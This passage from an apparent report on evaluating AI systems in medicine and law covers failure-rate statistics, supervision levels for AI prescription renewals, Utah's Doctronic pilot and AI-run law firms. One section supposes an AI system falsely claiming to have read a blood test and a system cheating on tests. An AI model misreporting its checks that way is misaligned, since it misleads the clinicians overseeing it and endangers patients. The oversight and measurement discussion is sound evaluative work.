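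Other results are less encouraging. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* cites one mini-CEX study that needed 50 encounters to reach a reliability of 0.8, and another that needed only eight with a single examiner. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, found an average reliability of 0.66 across OSCE stations in 39 studies, with communication skills less consistent from station to station than clinical skills. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* describes a Swiss study in which trainees needed 12 assessments of entrustable professional activities, from four supervisors, to get above 0.7. Nair and colleagues found that 12 mini-CEXs and five case-based discussions were not precise enough for assessing foreign-trained doctors until they added six multisource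 feedback results.

### Why reliability is the wrong target for one system

All of these numbers measure how well an assessment tells candidates apart, but a clinic with one intake system has only one candidate. Suppose ten trainees each miss exactly one emergency in 20. Their scores would have a reliability of zero however many cases the examiners watched, because the trainees don't differ. The examiners could still measure the miss rate, which is what a patient would care about, as precisely as they liked by watching more cases.

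Twelve encounters may be enough to rank trainees with a reliability of 0.80 but too few to rule out frequent serious mistakes. A trainee who makes no serious mistake in those 12 could still make one in up to 22% of encounters. Medical schools can accept this uncertainty because trainees have also taken exams, work under supervision, and usually ask for help when they don't know what to do.

The reliability formula is useful when a hospital has to choose between several products. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalisability theory to five models, four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds, meaning the prompts and software around a model. The reliability of the models' ranking was 0.25, and 59% of the variance came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another, which resembles case specificity. With only five models, the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere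 from 0 to 0.88. The result is a reason not to choose a product from its score on one benchmark, but it is too uncertain to show that all such rankings are worthless.

Once the hospital has chosen, it needs to know how often the system fails. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, is a guide to estimating this, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. The hospital can know benchmark accuracy exactly, but it also needs to estimate generalised accuracy because it will use the system on patients who weren't in the test.

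### The rule of three

If a system fails seriously in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Keyhole surgery was growing quickly at the time, and some surgeons claimed that none of their patients had died. An AI vendor that reports no serious failures is making a similar claim.

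| Cases with no serious failure | Upper 95% limit | Most failures to expect in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The first row is about the size of the Boston clinic study, and the second is close to Utah's review thresholds for AI prescription renewals. The table gives the highest failure rates that fit the evidence, and the real rate may be much lower. An evaluator would need 300,000 cases without a serious failure to be confident that there are no more than ten in a million uses.

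If the system has a fault that affects 0.2% of cases, it would affect about 2,000 people in a million uses. An evaluator who observes 250 cases has about a 61% chance (0.998²⁵⁰) of never seeing the fault, and would need about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The three in the rule rises to 4.7 if the evaluator sees one serious failure, so one failure in 250 cases gives an upper limit of 1.9%. It also rises if she wants to be sure about several things at once, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out for software that reads financial documents. To be 95% confident about ten kinds of failure together, she can test each at 99.5% confidence, which raises the three to 5.3. The upper limit for each kind is then 2.1% after 250 cases without a failure.

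The rule also depends on observers noticing the failures. If they catch only a third, 100 apparently clean chats are compatible with a failure rate of 9%.

Evaluators shouldn't use textbook error bars when they have observed only a small number of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against them for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When a system has no failures, these error bars have zero width, so 12 cases without a failure would seem to prove that the system never fails.

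Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a deliberately cautious limit can mislead when someone uses it in a later calculation as if it were the best estimate. They prefer a Bayesian approach, in which the evaluator starts with a range of plausible failure rates based on what she already knows, then adjusts it to fit the results. If she starts from one of the two standard ranges that assume almost nothing, 250 cases without a failure give an average failure rate of 0.4% or 0.2%. Those rates mean 4,000 or 2,000 failures in a million uses, well below the rule of three's upper limit of 12,000.

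Winkler and his co-authors are right that a clinic shouldn't treat 12,000 as a forecast when comparing the system with a nurse. But their method works best with good earlier information. For an AI system, that information often comes from the vendor and is about an older version, so the rule of three is a safer basis for deciding whether to let the system work alone.

### Errors that every copy shares

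Different doctors make different mistakes. One may be tired, and another may never have learned that a heart attack can feel like indigestion. If the first doctor misses a heart attack, the next one has a fair chance of catching it. An AI system with the same overall failure rate may miss the heart attack in every patient who describes the pain in a particular way, at every clinic that uses the system, and a second copy will probably miss it too.

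*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this on 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that *n* copies are worth is

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones. A prediction market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%.

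A clinic that buys its second opinion from another company may still have this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, perhaps partly because their training data overlap. Computer scientists call this sameness algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still do more harm overall than a mixture of noisier judges.

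Forecasting questions probably exaggerate the problem, since every sensible forecaster is wrong when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than they would by chance, even if neither has influenced the other. The same is true of two doctors, so to find out how much worse shared errors are with AI, the clinic could give the same emergencies to the system and to a dozen clinicians, then look for cases that the system always misses and most of the clinicians catch.

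### Clustered cases

Test encounters can also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose the clinic writes 50 chest-pain scripts and runs each one 100 times, for 5,000 encounters. If runs of the same script tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.5, the formula for copies gives an effective sample size of 5,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 99. If none of the runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, not the 0.06% the clinic might have calculated by treating all 5,000 encounters as independent.

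*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model using 90 prompts. This design works well for measuring how often a model fails when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, but it covers only 90 situations. The paper also shows why the evaluator has to define a failure before she counts any, since whether GPT-OSS or Gemma looks safer depends on whether gibberish counts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14%.

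Ignoring clusters can make the margin of error much too small. *evalci* (2026), a free program for analysing AI evaluations, cites a 2024 finding by Miller that margins of error can more than triple once researchers account for repeated sampling of the same question. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, an evaluator whose margin triples effectively has only a ninth as many cases as she thought.

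Real encounters also come in clusters. Patients return with the same problem, and a clinic's patients may share a local way of describing it. The evaluator should record the patient, clinician and site for every case so she can estimate how similar results are within each group.

### Emergencies, subgroups and sites

A large sample of ordinary chats can contain very few emergencies, which are the cases that matter most. If one chat in 200 is an emergency, 1,000 real chats will include about five. A system that recognises all five could still be missing up to 45% of emergencies. It would have to recognise 300 emergencies without a miss to lower that limit to 1%. Finding that many would take about 60,000 ordinary chats, so the clinic will have to use simulated patients for most of these cases.

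The clinic should also set a separate number of cases for each group of patients it is worried about, because a random sample may include too few of them. Suppose the test covers 400 patients over 75 and 400 younger ones, and finds eight failures among the older patients and two among the younger. The failure rates are 2% and 0.5%. If only a fifth of the clinic's patients are over 75, the overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%, compared with 1.25% in the test. The clinic should report the rate for each group along with the 0.8%, because the overall rate alone doesn't show that older patients face four times the risk.

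Hospitals also differ, and studying more patients at one hospital doesn't show how a system will perform at others. If three randomly chosen hospitals have used a system without serious problems, up to 63% of all hospitals could still have them. With ten hospitals, the limit is 26%. Vendors seldom choose their first customers at random, so the true limits may be higher. Penda Health's study was large, but all its clinics belonged to one company and used the same software. A hospital with a different records system should treat that result as a reason to run its own test.

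Researchers at Princeton University told NIST in 2026 that accuracy on a benchmark was "necessary but insufficient". They had tested 14 leading models in over 500 runs, using 12 measures of reliability. They thought their results fitted a growing number of reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks. Although they called the findings preliminary, the findings are a good reason to collect some local cases before relying on a vendor's score, however large the vendor's sample.

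### What an update does to earlier evidence

An update can make much of this evidence obsolete. Suppose the clinic observes 300 chats a month and the vendor changes the model every month. If the clinic has to start counting again with each version, it can never get its upper limit below 1%, even if it sees no failures in ten years. The contract therefore needs to limit how often the vendor can update the system, or the clinic needs a way to carry some evidence over from one version to the next.

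It can do this by giving both versions the same cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on one benchmark. It calculates the improvement from two numbers:

improvement = share of cases only the new version passes − share only the old version passes

Suppose the clinic has 2,000 saved cases. The new version passes 30 that the old one failed, and fails six that the old one passed. The pass rate has risen by 1.2 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be luck. But the clinic should read the six transcripts before it approves the update, since the new version may have missed a heart attack that the old one caught.

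If the new version fails none of the cases that the old one passed, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the rate of such new failures. If the old version also had no serious failures in 1,000 real chats, the limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. The clinic can add the two limits and conclude that the new version fails in at most 0.45% of cases. It can be only about 90% confident of this, because either limit could be wrong.

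The calculation works only if the saved cases resemble the clinic's current patients and the vendor hasn't tuned the new version on those cases. Old transcripts are also of limited use because they contain no answer if the new version asks a different question, so the clinic needs simulated patients who can respond.

### What is easier with software

A clinic can do all this retesting because software doesn't get tired. The clinic can run 3,000 simulated encounters overnight, whereas the British gastroscopy trainees had a median of six forms each. Marking takes longer, because without an automated examiner, clinicians would need 500 hours at ten minutes per transcript.

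The evaluator still has to decide when to stop. The rule of three assumes that she chose the number of cases in advance. If she keeps testing until she gets 1,500 clean cases in a row, she will eventually get them even from a system with the 0.2% fault. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that calculates, after each case, an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit is designed to hold throughout testing, so the evaluator can check it as often as she likes and stop when it falls below her threshold. The method can also allow for mistakes by an automated examiner. But the limit covers only new kinds of failure. It excludes a missed allergy that testing has already revealed, even one that turns up in every fiftieth case, and the clinic still has to fix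 it.

Researchers have also tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to misbehave on each test query, then uses the riskiest queries to predict the worst that will turn up among many more queries. Its forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The method assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, and the paper suggests building tests from past use.

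*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the set consisted of 309 queries, each paraphrased 25 times, and the researchers split it at random, so most queries in the 70% were probably rewordings of queries in the 30%. A clinic can't count on equally close predictions when new patients describe unfamiliar symptoms.

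Logs also help the clinic find similar misses, both in testing and in monitoring after approval. After a miss like the one with the man sleeping in an armchair, the clinic can search a year of chats for other patients who mentioned sleeping upright, and phone anyone who may still need care. It could search a doctor's notes too, but if she hadn't realised the armchair mattered, she probably wouldn't have written it down.

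## Deciding how much supervision an AI system needs

A clinic might use an AI system that reads a patient's record and recommends whether to renew a drug, with a doctor approving each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If she finds no serious mistakes in a few hundred renewals, the clinic may consider whether she still needs to check every one. In medical training, a decision about how much supervision a trainee needs is called an entrustment decision.

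### Five levels of supervision

Supervisors usually place a trainee on a five-level scale for each entrustable professional activity. The clinic can adapt the scale to its renewal system.

| Level | Trainee | Renewal system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches but does not act | Makes recommendations that nobody acts on |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor in the room | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
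| 3 | Acts alone, with a supervisor close by | Issues renewals, and a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards |
| 4 | Works unsupervised | Issues renewals, and a doctor reviews a sample |
| 5 | Supervises others | Checks another system's renewals |

The supervision levels used for medical residents fit AI systems least well at level 3. A nearby supervisor can often stop a resident before she does harm, but a doctor who reviews an AI system's prescription renewal the next morning may find that the patient has already taken the first tablet.

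*Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ad hoc from formal entrustment decisions. A surgeon who leaves the room while a resident closes a wound has made an ad hoc decision, which covers one patient on one day. In a formal decision, a committee uses evidence from many encounters to decide how much supervision the resident needs for that kind of work from then on.

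Committees don't always grant independence on schedule. Chen's *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform* covers 3,504 formal decisions about 292 ear, nose and throat residents in Taiwan. The residents reached the level expected for their year in 73% of the decisions, and the shortfall was greatest among senior residents. The odds of reaching that level were less than half as high in programmes whose committees held reviews less often, so some residents may have been ready before their committee reviewed them.

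AI systems also receive ad hoc entrustment, often by accident. When a doctor approves her fortieth renewal of the morning without opening the chart, she has moved the system to level 4 (unsupervised practice) for that patient, even if the committee set a lower level.

### What supervisors weigh besides ability

Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues start from a general theory in which trust depends on a person's ability, integrity and benevolence (good intentions). Studies of how supervisors judge trainees add agency, reliability and humility. Humility, which means knowing one's limits and asking for help, matters so much because a supervisor outside the room can step in only if the trainee calls, so a resident of average skill who calls at the right moment may deserve more independence than a brilliant one who never does.

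Gin and colleagues' 2025 framework for AI, published in *Academic Medicine*, keeps the three general qualities. For an AI tool, ability means doing the task accurately, integrity means transparency and honesty, and benevolence means alignment with ethical principles. The framework is meant for educational work, so anyone who uses it to assess a clinical system has to define integrity and benevolence as behaviours they can count.

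The clinic could measure integrity by checking the system's claims about what it did against its log. If the system writes "I reviewed her latest blood test" in 200 renewals and the log shows that it opened the test in 188, it made a false claim in 6% of them. The clinic can also block access to the blood test in a trial copy of the system and count how often the copy still claims to have read it.

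If a clinic switches to a faster model from the same developer, as the Boston researchers did partway through their study, it should measure the new model's integrity. It should do this before measuring ability, because a system may have gotten its test scores by cheating.

Benevolence is harder to measure. Evaluators could examine cases where the patient's interests differ from the vendor's. If the vendor also sells video visits with doctors, independent doctors could check how often the system sends patients to a paid visit they don't need. They should also look for patients who needed a visit and got a quick renewal instead.

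### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has publicly tried this kind of staged entrustment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers AI health advice and video visits, and the renewal service opened in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title, sets the terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days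 or pass the case to a doctor, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's review. Patients pay a $4 fee, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the signed list includes the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, for which the memo proposes requiring a recent blood test.

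The agreement sets out three phases:

- **Phase 1:** doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase 2:** doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the system has issued it.
- **Phase 3:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

These correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4. The proposal also calls for a language model to check all patient conversations, which is level 5 work, but includes no method for establishing that the model is fit to do it.

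Other accounts describe the phases differently. A law firm's note from January, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), applies the figure of 250 to each drug class. The signed text has no such rule, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agreement has changed. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. (The signed text counts patients, which isn't quite the same, since some patients renew several drugs.)

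The new rule is much safer because, under the old one, the system could have advanced on its record with allergy tablets and then renewed blood thinners without prior review. If the groups are the nine or so classes in the signed drug list, doctors will review more than 2,000 prescriptions before every group has advanced.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase 2. The agreement requires review of every case, and the office's list of amendments doesn't include a change to that requirement.

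The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no thresholds that Doctronic has to meet. Utah's second renewal pilot, with the psychiatric company Legion Health, is better because it sets them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000.

Doctronic's evidence before launch also came from a different kind of work. Its proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care involves decisions such as how to treat a new sore throat, not whether a heart patient should stay on the same tablets for another three months.

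### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

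The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also objects that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board then ratified its letter unanimously at a public meeting on 21 May, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two sides have since set up a working group.

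The state's reply defends phase 1 well but phases 2 and 3 less well. Those later phases are the purpose of the pilot, and in them nobody checks a renewal before the patient gets it. The May memo concedes the board's points that a patient's full record is most useful in long-term illness and that the system may not have that record. But it argues that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew drugs without one, and recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share theirs.

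The memo also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. For the blood thinner apixaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding before each refill, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The office has since removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, in effect demoting the system to level 1 for both.

### What the first results show

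The state published results from the first five months in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. One doctor or the other approved 97% of the recommendations. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors thought 69% of those escalations were appropriate and the rest were too cautious.

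The 97% figure is misleading. Since the second doctor saw only cases that the first hadn't approved, her opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Suppose there were 1,000 recommendations. The first doctor approved 910 and queried 90, and the second approved 60 of those 90. If the second doctor was just as strict overall, she would also have queried 60 of the 910 that the first approved:

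| | Second doctor approves | Second doctor queries |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor approves** | 850 | 60 |
| **First doctor queries** | 60 | 30 |

On that assumption, 97% of the recommendations have approval from at least one doctor, but only 85% have approval from both. The 91% figure is fairer, and both it and the 97% would fall short of Legion's 98% threshold.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. In the same table, the two doctors agree with each other in 88% of cases (850 + 30), and each agrees with the AI in 91%. But the table includes only cases that the AI would renew, so a system that renewed all 1,000 without checking them would also get 91%. The benchmark also counts a dangerous renewal and a harmless difference of opinion as one disagreement each.

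The escalations are better evidence that the system can tell cases apart. If "too cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, doctors favoured renewal in 91% of the cases where the system recommended it and 31% of those it escalated. The system agreed with the doctor on about 85% of all requests, compared with 74% if it had recommended renewal every time.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. With 100 recommendations, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate of 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%. Regulators should publish the number of cases alongside any percentages.

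The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been honest, but Doctronic needed high agreement to advance. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system never asked about a new painkiller, the reviewer had little chance of noticing that the painkiller interacts with the patient's blood pressure drug, and would probably have agreed with the renewal. An independent doctor could phone a random sample of patients, take the history again and decide before seeing what the system recommended.

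In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for not planning an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, according to the slides. For now, the reassuring findings come largely from Doctronic, the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported after about three months that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic itself supplied the analysis that rated disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

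### How supervision weakens

People get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading charts differs from searching images, but a doctor who has approved 200 good renewals in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be fine.

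The agreement rate can therefore rise because the system has improved or because the doctors have stopped checking its work. To find out which, the clinic can plant errors in the review queue, such as a renewal of spironolactone for a patient with a potassium of 6.3, and have the software block those renewals from reaching a pharmacy. If doctors catch 38 of 40 planted errors in January but only 27 of 40 in June, a high agreement rate in June is weak evidence that the system has improved.

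Companies also face commercial pressure to reduce supervision. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. A doctor's review probably costs the company more than the $4 a patient pays, so the business makes more sense at level 4, without that review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it had been too cautious. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would be a new candidate, so the earlier results would no longer fully apply.

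The state has its own reason to move the system past phase 1, because it scheduled most of its measurements of benefit for the later phases. If the pilot stays in phase 1, the office will learn little about whether AI renewals help anyone.

The programme is growing. Bruce (2026) reported in October in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Stevens (2026) reported the launch of pilots in prescription renewal, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

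In the acne pilot, Nolla Health's system has more authority than Doctronic's because it can start a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions to 500 patients, with daily reviews after they are issued, and finally a doctor reviews a weekly sample. The first phase is shorter than Doctronic's, which may be reasonable because Nolla's system can only choose among approved creams and other topical treatments, and a wrong choice is unlikely to put anyone in hospital.

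Doctronic's agreement has no rule for moving back a phase. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and end the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. The office can also end it at any time for any reason. But cancelling a public pilot is drastic, and officials may put up with a run of moderate errors to avoid it. A rule that sends one group of drugs back to phase 1 would be much easier to use.

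### A rule for moving up and down

The clinic could write its own rule before the renewal system handles its first case. The rule would apply to each group of drugs separately. A serious error would be a renewal that two independent doctors agree could have put the patient in hospital.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Up from level 2 to level 3 | 300 renewals with no serious error, and doctors catch at least 36 of 40 planted errors |
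| Up from level 3 to level 4 | 1,000 more renewals that meet the same standard, with another 40 planted errors |
| Down to level 2 | One serious error, or one claim to have made a safety check that the log doesn't show |
| Down to level 1 | Any change to the model, prompt or record access, until the new version has passed the clinic's saved cases |
| Pause | Doctors catch fewer than 32 of 40 planted errors, or fall more than one working day behind with their reviews |

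The action in the last row is a pause because moving down to level 2 wouldn't help. At that level, the same doctors who had stopped noticing errors would approve each renewal. The clinic first needs to give them shorter queues or find other reviewers.

Suppose the system renews 300 blood pressure prescriptions without a serious error, the doctors catch 37 of the 40 planted errors, and the clinic's committee moves blood pressure renewals to level 3. At the 412th renewal after that, a doctor finds that the system renewed spironolactone for a woman with dangerously high potassium because it relied on an old note. Blood pressure renewals go back to level 2 that afternoon. The clinic phones her and searches the log for other renewals based on old notes. It finds seven, two of them for diabetes drugs, so it contacts those patients and moves diabetes renewals down as well. Once the vendor fixes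 the fault and the new version passes the saved cases, both groups start again at level 2 with a count of zero.

The clinic can work out in advance how strict this rule is. If doctors notice every serious error, these are the chances of getting through each stage without one:

| True rate of serious errors | 300 renewals | Next 1,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.7% |
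| 1% | 5% | Almost nil |

A system that makes a serious error in one renewal in 200 has about a one in five chance of reaching level 3, but almost no chance of reaching level 4. If the vendor can try three times, the chance of reaching level 3 rises to 53%. Doubling the number of renewals after each failure, from 300 to 600 to 1,200, cuts that to 26%.

The rule also holds back good systems. One that makes a serious error in only one renewal in 1,000 will probably drop back at least once before it reaches level 4. That seems acceptable for blood thinners, but for acne creams the clinic could reasonably ask for fewer cases and allow a mistake or two. The committee should set those numbers before it sees any results, and nobody on it should work for the vendor.

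## Authorising AI to provide legal services under supervision

In the earlier example of a firm that drafts demand letters, a lawyer reads and signs each one. Garfield.Law, a real firm in England, uses AI to recover unpaid business debts, and its founder plans to stop checking every document. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had licensed the firm. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates the licence to 14 March 2025.

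### What the SRA approved

Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, is a commercial litigator whose brother-in-law, a plumber, had customers who didn't pay. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a business uploads an unpaid invoice, and Garfield checks whether it is too late to sue and whether the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can file a claim for up to £10,000 in the small claims court, respond to the defence and prepare the trial papers.

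Language models do only part of this work. Young and his co-founder, the physicist Daniel Long, explained in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* that rule-based software controls what the models can do. Ordinary code, for example, checks the £10,000 limit and the deadline for suing. The team spends more time testing the system than building it, partly by having a language model play a user who may or may not have a debt to collect.

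The SRA announced several safeguards. Garfield can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. It takes a step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance. The SRA also sought reassurance that the firm had processes for checking work, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest.

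These are all controls on how the firm operates. Young recalled the SRA telling him that it would be more than good enough if Garfield performed at least as well as "a reasonably competent human". That is a standard of competence, but the SRA doesn't appear to have published any test of whether Garfield meets it.

The licence is also much broader than the service. It allows Garfield to conduct litigation, appear in court and do probate work, and the register lists only general conditions, with no mention of small debts or case law. The published licence already seems to allow claims about housing disrepair, which Young has considered taking on. The SRA may have agreed narrower terms with the firm, but a client can't find out from the register which tasks the regulator thinks the software can do, whereas an entrustable professional activity would name the task and its limits.

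### From checking every document to sampling

At the launch, Young told Legal IT Insider that he was checking everything before it went out and would later move to "risk-based sampling" (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*). The Law Gazette noted that he couldn't keep checking everything if the service became popular. That change would take Garfield from level 2 straight to level 4 on the five-level supervision scale. Young doesn't appear to have published what results would justify the move, whereas Utah's prescription pilot at least set a number of patients for each phase.

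Garfield had apparently not made the move by April 2026. Thomas reported in *Future of law* (2026) that a lawyer was still checking documents created with language models before they went out. Young said that lawyers seldom had to change anything, and that human checks could soon do more harm than good.

He may be right, but neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have published an error rate. The firm should be able to calculate one if it logs its lawyers' corrections. Suppose a lawyer reads 1,000 letters and changes 20 of them, and an outside lawyer then reviews all 1,000. If the outside lawyer finds that 15 of the changes fixed a mistake and two introduced one, the first lawyer's check did more good than harm. If the outside lawyer also finds 30 mistakes that the first lawyer missed, corrections were rare partly because the first lawyer checked poorly.

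### Garfield's first win at trial

In June 2026 Garfield announced what Young believes is the first court victory anywhere for an AI-powered law firm. According to the London law firm Slaughter and May, freelance HR consultant Tamires Camal Taquidir sued a client for £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield's system wrote the letter before claim, prepared the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and put together the trial bundle. A human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at Wandsworth County Court.

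*AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial, which conflicts with what Young said in April. Young's account seems more likely, since he runs the firm and much of the work on a case tried in June would have taken place while lawyers were still checking documents.

The win shows that Garfield's papers were good enough to take a contested claim to trial. It is weak evidence of how good they were, because the case depended on whether the two sides had made an oral agreement and what its terms were. The outcome of such a dispute doesn't reliably show how well the claim was prepared. The judgment is also unreported, so outsiders can't read how the judge assessed the evidence. Garfield says that clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000. To judge its work, an evaluator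 would also need to know how many claims failed and how many asked for the wrong sum.

### LawFairy and the rule-based approach

The second technology-only firm, LawFairy (2026), announced its authorisation in February 2026. It assesses whether people qualify for British visas and citizenship. Its founder, Raj Panasar, wrote the immigration rules into software, so the same facts always give the same result. Generative AI supports the interface but doesn't determine the legal answer. Panasar says in Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* that the system doesn't need ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others have tested it thousands of times.

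With this design, an evaluator doesn't have to run the same facts 50 times to see how much the answer varies. But if Panasar has encoded a rule wrongly, every client affected by that rule will get the wrong answer. Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, warns that the system may not recognise when someone's circumstances fall under an exception that the encoded rules don't cover.

LawFairy's first completed consumer case involved a Swiss man whose adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that LawFairy's £149 assessment identified the right category. A solicitor then found further unresolved issues and took the application through to approval. LawFairy intends clients to get legal advice from outside solicitors, so the service worked as planned, but the case is also a reason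 to doubt that the assessment is safe for someone who stops there to save money.

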